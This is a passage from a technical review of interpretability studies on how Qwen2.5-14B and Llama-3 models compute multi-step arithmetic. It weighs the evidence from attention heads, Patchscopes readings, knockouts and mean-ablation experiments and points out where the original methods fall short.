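Only a small share of the attention heads had much effect. They were spread throughout the network, with relatively many between layers 19 and 36.

### Early and late heads

Li and colleagues call an important head "late" if its strongest outgoing connection leads to an MLP layer at the last token, and "early" otherwise. These labels are based on a head's role rather than its layer, but they mostly match the layer order, since the early heads lie before layer 28 and the late ones mainly between layers 23 and 37.

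To find out what individual heads do, the team looked at their attention patterns, which show the positions each head moves information from and to. In the table, "14.2" means head 2 in layer 14. Most of the patterns come from the expression (a − b) + (c − d).

| Head | Attention pattern | Role suggested by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | between words of the instruction | understanding the task |
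| 14.2 | between brackets and operators | finding the range an operator applies to |
| 16.17 | between operators and numbers in multiplications | parsing multiplications |
| 16.19 | between different numbers | relating the numbers to each other |
| 19.19 | from an operator to the number after it | linking the operator to its second number |
| 19.35 | from the second number in a bracket to the closing bracket | understanding the part in brackets |
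| 32.17, 33.32 | from b and d to the last token | delivering numbers for the calculation |
| 35.11, 36.39 | from a and c to the last token | delivering numbers for the calculation |

Head 19.35 bears on whether a model works out a bracket as soon as it has read it. In 3 + (6 − 2), this head would bring the 2 to the ")". The model would need the 2 there to compute 4 at that position, but moving the 2 doesn't show that the model subtracts it there. The closing bracket might just be a convenient place to collect information from earlier in the expression.

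The role of head 0.4 is doubtful. Li and colleagues write that it carries information from the words "operations" and "specified" to the word "in", but the instruction printed in their paper contains none of these words. They presumably used another wording for this example. The method is also a problem, because the printed prompt puts the instruction before the expression. No position can attend to later ones, so the model processes the instruction identically in the clean and the perturbed run. The head's output at the instruction's words is therefore the same in both runs, which makes the difference in the formula zero, and so the score is zero too.

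Head 0.4 must therefore get its high score from some other position, such as the numbers or operators. It strongly affected all kinds of expressions, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it deals with the task in general. But a head in the first layer that helps join the digits 5, 2 and 3 into 523 would also be useful for every expression.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

EAP-IG can score the query-key part of a head, which controls where the head attends, separately from the value-output part, which controls what it copies. Li and colleagues found that the value-output part generally had the larger effect, as they expected, because it directly determines the head's output.

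The difference was much greater for early heads, whose query-key part had very little effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to the heads' different roles. An early head moves information within a fixed sequence, for instance from a number to the bracket after it, so it can follow much the same path every time. A late head has to search the context for whatever the next token requires, so its queries and keys matter more.

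The perturbed prompts suggest a simpler explanation, because they change the numbers or operators but leave the brackets in place. If head 19.35 always attends from the closing bracket to the number before it, its attention pattern is the same in 3 + (6 − 2) and 3 + (6 − 1). Replacing its queries and keys with those from the other run then changes nothing, however important it is that the head attends to the right place. The number it copies does change, and this appears in the value-output part. The low score therefore shows that the path is stable when the numbers change, not that the model could do without the mechanism that selects the path.

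### Does a head that attends to brackets parse them?

An attention pattern is fairly weak evidence for a role such as parsing. Head 14.2 attends between brackets and operators, as we would expect if it identified which operator the brackets enclose. But the pattern doesn't show what the head copies or whether any later layer uses it. Heads also attend to tokens for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined the three attention heads that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks they tested in Llama-3.2-3B, from addition to science questions. One was what researchers call an attention sink, directing 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the body of the prompt.

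The high score of head 14.2 shows that it has some effect. However, the brackets are identical in both prompts, so the score can only reflect the effect of changing a number or operator. The head might pass on the operator without encoding the bracket's position.

A better test would use expressions in which the grouping changes the answer, such as 9 − (4 − 2) = 7 and (9 − 4) − 2 = 3. If head 14.2 carries information about what the brackets enclose, removing it should make the model give 3 for the first expression more often than any other wrong answer. Random errors would show only that the model uses the head for something. Li and colleagues later removed the early heads, but as a group, so their result can't show what any single head contributes.

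The evidence is stronger for two-number arithmetic, where the attention heads' proposed role is only to fetch the numbers and the operator. Zhang and colleagues supported the attention patterns with knockout experiments, and Nikankin and colleagues also tested what information the heads carried.

### The position of the brackets

Li and colleagues compared the scores of the MLP layers for (a ∘ b) ∘ c and a ∘ (b ∘ c) and found little difference. They conclude that the model uses the same components to parse brackets in either place.

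The conclusion is plausible, since it would be strange for the model to have a separate set of layers for each case. But the comparison is not very sensitive, because it scores whole MLP layers, and a layer can get the same overall score in both cases even if its thousands of neurons do different things. The perturbed prompts again limit the result, because they never move the brackets.

Patching directly between the two groupings would be difficult with EAP-IG because, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, the method needs a perturbed prompt that is aligned with the clean one. The expressions (9 − 4) − 2 and 9 − (4 − 2) have the same number of tokens, but the 9 is the second token in one and the first in the other. Comparing them position by position would therefore match a number with a bracket.

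### Different heads for different operations

The team also sorted the expressions into ten groups by the two operations they contain, such as "+ and ×", and compared the heads important for each group. For each pair of groups, they calculated the intersection over union, which is the number of heads important for both groups divided by the number important for at least one. If two groups have 20 important heads each and share 15, the result is 15/25, or 0.6.

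For both early and late heads, the overlap was high in three regions: one for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and one for division. In the table, for example, head 16.17 had a strong effect only in expressions with a multiplication, and its next strongest effect was in those with a division. Head 32.17 contributed to all expressions with only addition and subtraction, but its effect was zero or negative for multiplication and division.

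High overlap within a group is not very surprising. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. The circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, although most of the tasks were unrelated. Removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Many of the shared parts were MLP layers that are probably used for all kinds of text. Hanna and colleagues warn that moderate overlap is weak evidence about whether two tasks share a mechanism. They recommend running one task's circuit on the other task, which would be a good experiment for addition and multiplication.

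The low overlap between operations is more informative, because parts that serve every task would raise it. Li and Subramani found that addition was an exception to their general result. When they removed only the parts that belonged to its circuit and not to another task's, accuracy on addition fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic therefore seems to depend on some parts of its own. It is harder to say whether multiplication and addition depend on different parts, partly because the multiplication problems used smaller numbers and partly because the circuits found depend on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani tried a different method, relevance patching, its circuits overlapped with those from EAP-IG by only 0.23 for the same task.

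### Compared with two-number sums

Attention heads carry information from the positions of the numbers to the MLP layers at the last token, much as they do for a sum such as 187 + 67. In Qwen2.5-14B, these heads are somewhat later in the network, mainly in layers 23 to 37 of 48, compared with layers 12 to 17 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B. Because the models differ, the harder task may not be the reason.

The specialization of the heads is only partly a difference from simple arithmetic, although Li and colleagues present it as one. Nikankin and colleagues had already found heads for particular operations in Llama-3-8B. Addition and subtraction each used six heads and shared only four of them, although the 20 heads used for multiplication included all six used for subtraction. But the same three heads fetched the numbers for every operation, whereas in Qwen2.5 some of the fetching heads, such as head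 32.17, seem to work only for certain operations.

A more important difference is that early heads move information within the expression before the late heads collect it. For two-number sums, Nikankin and colleagues could block attention into the number and operator positions without harming the circuit. Mixed expressions probably need this earlier step because the answer depends on which numbers belong together.

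However, Qwen2.5 splits 523 into digits, so some of the early heads may be combining digits instead of parsing the expression. Li and colleagues report a similar distribution of important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't split these numbers. This is evidence against the digit explanation, but Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest of the four models at the task. Testing Qwen2.5 on 523 + 172 and on (523 − 54) + 172 would show more directly which early heads it needs only when there is something to parse.

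## Mixed expressions in Qwen2.5-14B: when an intermediate result appears

Li and colleagues tested whether 4, the intermediate result in 3 + (6 − 2), ever appears in the states of Qwen2.5-14B. They used Patchscopes, a method in which the model turns one of its own states into text.

### Reading a state with zeros

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Patchscopes* as a general way to inspect states. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a state, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the state at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers finish the run, and the output shows what they could extract from the saved state. For instance, the second prompt can be "The largest city in x", with a state from the words "United States" replacing the state at x. If the model continues with "New York City", it was able to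 recover that fact from the saved state. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state goes in at the very end, so only the output matrix acts on it.

For arithmetic, Li and colleagues used a second prompt made of zeros:

1. Run the model on "3 + (6 − 2) =" and save the state at one position after one layer.
2. Run it on "0 + (0 − 0) =" up to a chosen layer.
3. Replace the state at the "=" with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

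An output of 7 means the saved state yielded the final result, 4 means it yielded the intermediate result, and 3, 6 or 2 means it yielded one of the original numbers. Li and colleagues define the resolution rate as the share of expressions that yield the expected value. They measured it at the positions of the numbers and at the last token, for all 32 forms with two operations.

The run on the zeros can't attend to the 3, the 6 and the 2, so any information it has about them must come from the saved state. But it can still attend to the zeros, and its remaining layers can still calculate.

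### From the numbers to the result

At the number positions, the resolution rate of the numbers falls slowly from around layer 15, then quickly around layer 30. At the last token, the rates for the intermediate and final results start to rise around layer 31. This agrees with the connection scores, which shift from the numbers to the last token at the same depth. Li and colleagues conclude that the model moves the numbers to the last token and calculates only there, instead of calculating values one by one as it processes the text.

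They also conclude that after layer 30 the states at the number positions no longer contain the numbers. The readings don't establish this, because attention copies information without deleting it from its source, and a number can become hard to read for another reason. The state at the "6" is also used to predict the next token, which is a minus sign. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that when their method did worse than a trained probe, it was almost always in the later layers, and they suggest that states there shift towards predicting the next token. The readings might therefore drop around layer 30 even if no attention head copied the 6 to another position. The connection scores are better evidence on this point, because they measure whether the answer still depends on these positions.

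### Three types of expression

Li and colleagues sorted the 32 forms into three types by how the intermediate result's resolution rate at the last token changes.

| Type | Resolution rate of the intermediate result | Forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises, then falls while the final result keeps rising | 9 | (a + b) + c, a + (b − c), a ÷ (b + c) |
| 2 | rises together with the final result | 16 | (a − b) − c, a × (b + c), (a ÷ b) ÷ c |
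| 3 | stays almost flat | 7 | (a + b) − c, (a + b) × c, a − (b − c) |

The expression 3 + (6 − 2) belongs to type 1. Li and colleagues think that for expressions of this type, the model first produces the intermediate result (here, 4) and then turns it into the final answer (7) a few layers later. They call this a form of arithmetic "reasoning" that runs across the layers at one position rather than across the text. They make this claim for only nine of the 32 forms.

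The rise in the type 1 curve needs an explanation, but the fall after it adds little to the case. The run on the zeros gives one answer for each saved state, so a state that yields 7 can't also count as yielding 4, even if it still contains the 4. As more expressions reach the final result, the rate for the intermediate result has to go down.

For the same reason, the type 2 pattern can't describe what happens in a single expression, unless the two results are equal. It must come from averaging over many expressions, some of which yield the intermediate result at a given layer while others already yield the final one.

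The intermediate result may also equal the final result fairly often. Among all expressions of the form (a × b) × c with positive whole numbers and a result below 1,000, about 24% have c = 1, so a × b is already the final result. Li and colleagues say only that they sampled at random. If they sampled evenly from all valid expressions, the two curves would rise together for about a quarter of these examples even if the model never computed a × b as a separate step. In (a + b) + c, the intermediate and final results are equal only when c is 0.

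### What separates the forms

Li and colleagues list the forms of each type but don't explain why each form belongs to its type. Sorting their list by the operation outside the brackets, which is done last in the standard order of operations, shows a partial pattern.

| Last operation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| − | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| × | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| ÷ | 1 | 6 | 1 |

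The intermediate result has its own phase in nearly all forms that end with an addition, but in only two of the other 24. For example, if the expression starts with (a + b), the intermediate result rises and falls when an addition follows, but stays flat when a subtraction, multiplication or division follows. The operation inside the brackets also matters.

This is odd if the model follows the school order, because (a + b) + c and (a + b) − c both require a + b. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so all states up to the closing bracket are identical in (312 + 245) + 127 and (312 + 245) − 127. Any difference between the two forms can only arise from the second operator onward.

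When the second operation is an addition, the intermediate result appears, even though the model could add all three numbers in one step. Perhaps the model does combine all three in one step when the second operation is a subtraction, but that wouldn't explain why it treats the two cases differently.

Comparing (a + b) × c with a × (b + c) is cleaner because both forms cover the same calculations with the numbers in a different order, and a factor of 1 is equally likely in both. Yet the sum stays flat in (a + b) × c and rises with the final result in a × (b + c). Cases where the sum equals the final result therefore can't fully explain the type 2 pattern. The order of the numbers must affect either how the model calculates or how well the method reads its states.

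### What counts as reading 469

In 3 + (6 − 2), the intermediate result, 4, is a single token. Most numbers in these experiments can be larger. For example, the intermediate result in (523 − 054) + 172 is 469, which takes three tokens in Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues don't state whether they compared the expected value with the whole output number or only its first digit, and both choices have drawbacks.

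If only the first digit had to match, a "4" would count as 469. A digit chosen at random from 1 to 9 would match one time in nine, and the model's guesses would probably match by chance more often if both they and the true values lean towards small digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes such a lean in real-life numerical data and argues that it carries over to the number tokens in training text. Li and colleagues also report the average layer at which a value first appeared, which suggests that they counted a value as found if it appeared in any layer. Every expression would then have several chances to match by luck, and an almost flat curve could simply reflect chance matches.

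If the method had to read out the whole number, it might miss values that are there. At the last token, Qwen2.5 only has to predict the "6" of 641, so its state there may not hold all three digits of 469. The run on the zeros would also have to write three tokens in a row. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that when an output has several tokens, the later ones can still attend to the original states at the replaced position in the layers below the replacement. Here those states come from an expression made of zeros.

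Testing Llama-3.1-8B would have avoided the problem, because that model has a single token for 469. But Li and colleagues continued with only one of the three weaker models, Gemma-2-9B, because the three performed so differently from Qwen2.5. Gemma-2-9B also splits numbers into digits. Expressions whose values are all below 10 would also have avoided the problem, and Li and colleagues used such expressions elsewhere in the paper to fine-tune small models.

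### Other wordings, another lens and another model

Li and colleagues repeated the readings with three other wordings. One asks "x = (523 - 054) + 172, what is the value of x?". Another splits the expression into two equations, x = 523 − 054 and y = 172 + x, and asks for y. The third is a short story about a share price. The intermediate result followed similar curves in all of them, so the three types don't depend on the exact format of the prompt.

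In the story, the final result appeared much less often and the forms differed more from each other. Li and colleagues attribute this to the deeper understanding that the story requires, but its wording may also contribute. In their example, a share starts at $523, falls by $54 and then rises to "002 times its original value". They expect $938, which is twice 469, but a reader could take the original value to be $523 and answer $1,046. The expected answer also begins with a dollar sign, so if the model writes it that way, its last token has to predict the sign rather than a digit.

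They also repeated the readings with the logit lens and found curves consistent with those from Patchscopes. The two methods are closely related, so this is not fully independent confirmation. But it does settle part of the question about digits, because in Qwen2.5 the logit lens can match only one digit of a larger number.

Gemma-2-9B showed a similar trend to Qwen2.5, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one model. However, Gemma solves fewer of these expressions and has the same problem with digits.

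### Who does the subtraction?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that in Patchscopes, the layers after the replacement can add information, so a value in the output need not have been in the saved state. In their example with the largest city, the second prompt is meant to make the model add information. The saved state only has to identify the United States, and the model can supply New York City. This is a serious weakness in arithmetic, where a saved state that contains a 6, a minus sign and a 2 could produce a 4 because the remaining layers of the run on the zeros can subtract.

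In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested how serious this problem is for factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes gave the right answer in 38% of cases on average, even though an answer counted if it appeared for any layer where they inserted the state. Given only the original text and the question, the same model got 64% right. The team also trained models to reconstruct the input text from a single state. On half of the tasks, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as Patchscopes. A correct reading may therefore show only that the state still contains the input. They didn't test arithmetic, but there too the input is enough to work out the answer.

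This could produce the whole type 1 pattern even if the original run never computes a 4 and instead combines all three numbers in one step. Suppose the last token's state has already collected the 6, the minus sign and the 2, but not the 3. After the transfer, the heads that would have read the 3 read a 0 instead, and the remaining layers compute 0 + (6 − 2) = 4. A state taken a few layers later also contains the 3, so the output is 7. The intermediate result would therefore rise and then fall, as Li and colleagues observed.

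It would also explain why this pattern is so common when the last operation is an addition. Replacing a missing number with 0 would leave a sum unchanged but turn a product into 0. But it doesn't explain why the curve stays flat for (a + b) − c, where a 0 in place of c should leave a + b just as visible.

Li and colleagues give only one example of a zero expression, 0 + (0 − 0), which has the same operators as 3 + (6 − 2). If they matched the operators for every form, some zero expressions would have divided by zero. If they used 0 + (0 − 0) throughout, the operators often didn't match. They also don't report the layer at which they inserted the saved states, so readers can't tell how many layers were left for further calculation.

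The logit lens result is the best evidence against this objection, because the lens skips the layers that could do the subtraction. If it shows a 4 before the 7 for 3 + (6 − 2), the state must already favour the 4, which doesn't occur in the question. The agreement between the two methods therefore supports the view that the model forms intermediate results in type 1 expressions. The evidence is weaker for longer numbers, where a "4" could also come from the 054.

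### Replacing the early heads

The model may form the 4 without using it to get the 7. Li and colleagues tested this with what they call a knockout. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from another expression, such as 9 − (3 + 4), and read the states again.

The knockouts cover only the form (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4), which has two intermediate results. It avoids multiplication and division because Qwen2.5 isn't good enough at them in expressions with three operations. Its last operation is an addition, as in most forms where the intermediate result has its own phase.

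The first knockout replaced the early heads, which move information within the expression. This generally made the original numbers harder to read at their own positions. Li and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers need the early heads to represent the numbers properly. They also suggest that the model can't interpret the numbers without the heads that identify the task.

This doesn't fit easily with their suggestion that the numbers slowly become harder to read from layer 15 because early heads mix in information from the rest of the expression. If that were the main effect of these heads, removing it should make the numbers easier to read, or at least not harder. Both explanations can be true if different early heads do different jobs, but knocking the heads out as a group can't show whether they do.

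A simpler explanation is that some early heads join the digits of a number. Replacing their outputs would then mix in digits from another number, making the 523 unreadable even if no early head helped interpret the task or parse the brackets.

### Replacing the late heads

In (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4), the two differences appeared mainly at the MLP of layer 33, and the final result mainly from layer 36 onwards. For the MLPs of layers 33 and 36, Li and colleagues found the late heads that most affected each one at the last token, and replaced the top 16 or 32. The table gives the resolution rates.

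| Replaced heads | X1 − X2 | X3 − X4 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Top 16 for MLP 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| Top 32 for MLP 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Top 16 for MLP 36 | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| Top 32 for MLP 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Replacing the heads that feed MLP 33 harms both the intermediate and final results, while replacing those that feed MLP 36 harms only the final result. Li and colleagues infer that MLP 33 produces the differences and that MLP 36 uses them to compute the final result. The connection scores are consistent with this, since MLP 33 has the largest positive effect of the components that feed MLP 36.

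However, the heads that feed MLP 33 also carry the original numbers. The two most important, 32.17 and 33.32, attend to X2 and X4. Any method of computing (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4) needs X2 and X4, so replacing these heads should weaken the final result whether the model computes the two differences first or combines all four numbers at once. The knockout shows that the final and intermediate results depend on some of the same inputs, but not that the model computes the final result from the intermediate ones.

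The second row is also evidence against a simple chain. After the first 16 replacements, X3 − X4 was still readable almost as often as before, and X1 − X2 about three quarters as often. If the final result depended only on these two values, and they were damaged independently, the rate for the final result should have fallen to about 81% × 35/47 × 33/36, or 55%. It fell to 27%. The next 16 replacements lowered the rates for the intermediate results by another 8 and 12 points, but the rate for the final result by only one point. Most of the damage to the final result seems to come from something other than the loss of readable intermediate results.

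Even with no heads replaced, the final result appeared in 81% of the expressions and X3 − X4 in only 36%. So in at least 45% of the expressions, the final result appeared but X3 − X4 did not. Either the method misses many intermediate results, or the model often reaches the answer without them.

Knocking out the heads that feed MLP 36 is a weaker test than it looks, because the two most important heads, 35.11 and 36.39, lie above layer 33 and can't affect MLP 33's output. The intermediate results therefore survive partly because of the order of the layers. Li and colleagues note that some of the other heads in this group lie below MLP 33, and for those the result does show that MLP 33 can produce the intermediate results without them.

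Another difficulty is that heads 35.11 and 36.39 attend to X1 and X3. If the model already had the two differences at layer 33, it would only need to add them, not fetch the original numbers again. If it still needs X1 and X3 at layer 36, it may be combining the four numbers gradually, or using the differences for one part of the answer and the original numbers for another, perhaps to work out a carry. The heads might also move information other than the numbers.

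Li and colleagues report no control with random heads, which would help to judge the size of these effects. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 14B model has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so the knockouts changed at most 1.7% of its 1,920 heads. Zhang and colleagues had found that knocking out random heads in LLaMA2-7B did almost nothing, and the same may well be true here. Li and colleagues also measured the damage through Patchscopes, not through the model's own answers. Where a knockout caused a large drop, the remaining rate was between 21% and 27%. Part of that could be chance if a correctly guessed first digit counts as a match.

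A more direct test would separate the effect of the intermediate result from that of the original numbers. For example, 3 + (6 − 2) and 3 + (9 − 5) both have the intermediate result 4. If MLP 33 passes on only that result, swapping its output between the two runs should leave the answer at 7. Replacing its output in the 3 + (6 − 2) run with its output from 3 + (6 − 1), where the intermediate result is 5, should move the answer from 7 towards 8. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) uses minimal pairs to separate computed values from copied inputs in two-step equations.

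### The closing bracket

Li and colleagues read states and plot MLP scores only at the numbers and the last token, and all the intermediate results they report come from the last token. They don't cover the closing bracket, although it is the first position where the value of the bracketed expression is fully determined, and head 19.35 brings the expression's second number there.

This doesn't fully support their conclusion that the model doesn't calculate step by step as it reads. The model might compute 6 − 2 at the ")", and a late head might then copy the 4 to the "=". The 4 would appear at the last token around layer 31 either way. The attention patterns make this a little less likely, since the most important late heads attend to the numbers and not to the brackets. But in (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4), two of these heads attend to X2 and X4, the last number in each bracket. The model has read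 both inputs to the subtraction by then, so an early head could have brought X1 to the position of X2, and a late head that attends to X2 could be carrying the difference.

Applying Patchscopes to the states at the ")" and at the second number of each bracket could test this. A negative result would need some caution, because the model also uses those states to predict the next token. Ablation at these positions would be more conclusive.

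## Llama-3-8B with all calculation confined to the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, ran this kind of ablation on Meta's Llama-3-8B. Their expressions have two or three numbers and no brackets, such as 42 + 20 − 15. A model that calculates as it reads could compute the partial result 62 at the 20, because attention can bring the 42 there. The team removed all information about the 42 from that position, did the same at the other positions, and checked whether the model still answered 47.

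The numbers run from 0 to 100 and the results from 0 to 999, so each is a single token in Llama 3. In the three-number prompts, the last token is the space after the "=".

### Averaging over the other numbers

Replacing the state at the 20 with zeros, or with an average over all kinds of prompts, would remove the 20 along with the 42. Context-aware mean ablation (CAMA) keeps the 20. Mamidanna and colleagues run the model on many prompts that have a 20 in the same place but a different first number, such as 7 + 20 − and 88 + 20 −, and average the states at the 20:

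x̃ₜ = average of m(x′, t, L) over prompts x′ with x′ₜ = xₜ

Here m(x′, t, L) is the state at position t after the first L layers of a run on the prompt x′, and xₜ is the token at that position in the original prompt. The average x̃ₜ replaces the original state, and the remaining layers continue from there.

All the prompts in the average have the same operators. Suppose, for illustration, that the state at the 20 had separate entries for four facts, and that the first numbers average 50:

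| Entry | In 42 + 20 − 15 | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| This number | 20 | 20 |
| The number before it | 42 | 50 |
| Sum so far | 62 | 70 |
| Operator in front of it | + | + |

The averaged state at the 20 still contains the 20 and the plus sign, but it would be the same in 3 + 20 − 15, so later layers can't recover the 42 or the 62 from it. At the 15, the average is taken over both earlier numbers, and at the last token over all three. The state at the 42 is unchanged because no number comes before it.

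### Blocking attention

CAMA has to start at the first layer. To control which tokens exchange information in later layers, the team used attention-based peeking (ABP), which gives each position a list of positions it may attend to. It sets the attention scores for all other positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Mamidanna and colleagues use two kinds of list. With full peeking, the last token of 42 + 20 − 15 can attend to all three numbers and both operators, as in the normal model. With self-peeking, a token can attend only to itself. Every list also includes the marker that opens the text, the usual attention sink, because blocking attention to it ruined the model's performance.

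### Fifteen layers of waiting, two of transfer

For A + B + C, the team first averaged the states in more and more of the early layers. With the 32 layers numbered from 0, the model kept nearly all its accuracy when they averaged through layer 14, but accuracy collapsed when they included layer 15. They then restricted every token except the last to self-peeking from layer 15 onwards, which did not hurt accuracy. Finally, they stopped the last token from attending to the other tokens, starting from the top layer and working down. Accuracy stayed high as long as the last token could attend to them in layers 15 and 16.

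The result is a model in three stages, which they call the All-for-One subgraph:

| Layers | Numbers and operators | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | averaged states, with no information about the values of other numbers | averaged state, with no information about any of the numbers |
| 15–16 | attend only to themselves | attends to all tokens |
| 17–31 | attend only to themselves | attends only to itself |

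In 42 + 20 − 15, information about the three numbers first comes together at the last token, in layers 15 and 16. No other position ever has information about more than one of them.

### How often the restricted model is right

The team measure the restricted model s by its faithfulness, which is its accuracy on the prompts that the full model m answers correctly:

faithfulness(s) = P(s is right | m is right)

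The layer settings found on A + B + C in Llama-3-8B were also used for all other expressions and for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Expression | Llama-3-8B: full model | Llama-3-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: full model | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |

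The exception is A − B + C in Llama-3-8B. The full model solves only 29.6% of these expressions, and the restricted model solves only 31.2% of the ones the full model gets right, or about 9% of the total. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B has no consistent way of solving them. Low accuracy doesn't always cause low faithfulness, since the full model also misses a quarter of the A − B − C problems. But Llama-3.1-8B solves A − B + C well under the same restrictions, so these expressions don't inherently require a partial result at an earlier token. The paper doesn't report which wrong answers Llama-3-8B gives. If it often gave 7 for 42 − 20 + 15, it would be calculating 42 − (20 + 15), applying the minus sign to both following numbers.

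Surprisingly, faithfulness was lower for most two-number problems. In Llama-3-8B it was 0.854 for addition, 0.987 for subtraction, 0.710 for multiplication and 0.887 for division. The prompt format probably explains the addition result. The two-number prompts contain no spaces, as in "42+20=", and faithfulness rose to 1.000 when the team asked for the same sums in words ("The sum of 42 and 20 is"). They didn't test multiplication or division in words. They also didn't test either with three numbers, so their longer expressions never require the model to multiply before it adds.

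### The layers and heads that pass on the numbers

To test whether the full model needs layers 15 and 16, the team blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time, leaving everything else intact. In a three-number prompt, this removes only eight links between positions. Blocking them in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance for every kind of expression, and blocking them in layer 16 did so for all but two kinds.

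Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary without any averaging, using sums of two numbers with up to three digits. When Yan copied the last token's state from one sum into another, the model never gave the first sum's answer if the copying was done in the lower half of the network, and always did if it was done in the upper half. Accuracy stayed at 99.9% or more when Yan switched off all attention from layer 18 up, but was close to zero when the switched-off layers began at 17. Yan numbers the layers from 1, so layer 17 is Mamidanna and colleagues' layer 16, the last one in which their restricted model transfers information. (Yan's text and tables differ by one layer in places.) Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, traced three-number problems in Llama-3.1-8B,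 with a solved example in each prompt, and found that the numbers reached the "=" in layers 14 to 16.

Very few heads are needed for this. Mamidanna and colleagues removed heads one by one from the 64 in layers 15 and 16 of the restricted model, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. The model still got 95.5% of A + B + C problems right with 59 heads removed, and 95.0% of A + B − C problems right with 56 removed. Four heads remained in both cases. Three of these each attend to one number in A + B + C: head 21 in layer 16 to the first, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third.

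If these heads do the same in 42 + 20 − 15, the 20 and the 15 arrive one layer before the 42. The MLP in layer 15 could then combine them into 5 before the 42 arrives in layer 16, and the model would reach 47 without computing 62. The experiments don't show that it does this, but a search for A + B alone would miss it.

### Older models, word problems and code

Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J did too poorly on three-number problems, so the team tested them only on two numbers. Both needed the numbers earlier and took more layers to transfer them. The chosen settings use nine waiting layers in each model, then seven transfer layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J. Even so, faithfulness was only 0.44 to 0.79, and no sharp boundary separated settings that worked from those that didn't. The full models' accuracies were between 13% and 58%, so it is hard to say whether these models calculate differently or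 just less reliably.

The form of the question matters more. The restricted Llama-3-8B had a faithfulness of at least 0.9 in every case on plain questions in words, such as "What is the sum of 42 and 20?". But it failed on short stories about John's and Jane's cookies (0.005 for addition and 0.020 for subtraction) and on a line of Python that stores the numbers as a and b and prints a + b or a − b (0.001 and 0.020). The full model solved over 99% of both.

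Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that such prompts need extra components for understanding language or code. The missing ingredient may be more specific, because the averages are taken over prompts that differ only in their numbers. The averaged states therefore still contain whatever the model has worked out from the words by layer 14, including that Jane's cookies should be added to John's, but they lack the value of any number at another position. In the Python line, a natural way to calculate would be to bring the 42 to the "a" inside the print command, which the restricted model can't do. Alternatively, the last token may need more than two layers to collect the numbers from a longer text. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it reports these prompts only with the settings found for A + B + C.

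### What the averaging leaves in place

In Qwen2.5-14B, Li and colleagues found important early heads that move information within the expression before the last token collects it. This is compatible with the finding that the Llama model needs no exchange of numbers in its first 15 layers, because the averaged states for 42 + 20 − 15 all come from expressions of the form a + b − c. Any early head that links the minus sign to the third number does so in all these runs, so its contribution survives the averaging. The experiment therefore shows that the values of the numbers don't have to move early, but it doesn't rule out other contributions from early attention.

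Some evidence suggests that early attention is needed. The team tried four other ways of keeping the numbers apart in the first 15 layers, and all of them reduced faithfulness to zero. One let each token attend only to itself and the opening marker, and another ran each token through these layers as a separate prompt. Both cut each number off from the operators as well as the other numbers, so the state at the token 15 can't encode that a minus sign comes before it. Of the other two methods, one copied the input vectors unchanged and the other averaged over prompts of random tokens. Performance also fell when the team began the transfer stage at or before layer 6, which gives the numbers fewer layers with access to their context. But these failures could have another cause, because all of these methods may produce states that the later layers never receive in normal use.

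The averaging may also explain a result that Mamidanna and colleagues leave unexplained. In the full model, blocking the last token's attention in layer 13 lowered accuracy on A − B + C and A − B − C. Yet the restricted model, which has no information in layer 13 about the individual numbers, solves A − B − C almost perfectly. Both results would make sense if the last token receives information about the expression's operators in layer 13. Blocking attention there would remove that information, while averaging over expressions with the same operators would keep it.

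The expressions in this experiment also need less parsing than those given to Qwen. They have no brackets or multiplication, so the model only has to attach a sign to each number, without working out which numbers belong together. It also doesn't have to join digits, as some of Qwen's early heads may do. Mamidanna and colleagues say their methods would need extending to work on models that split numbers into digits.

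### Is this how the full model calculates?

The restricted model shows that Llama-3-8B can answer without a partial result at the 20. The full model might still form the 62 there and normally use it. The test on layers 15 and 16 doesn't rule this out, because it blocks everything the last token could read in the tested layer, whether 20 or 62.

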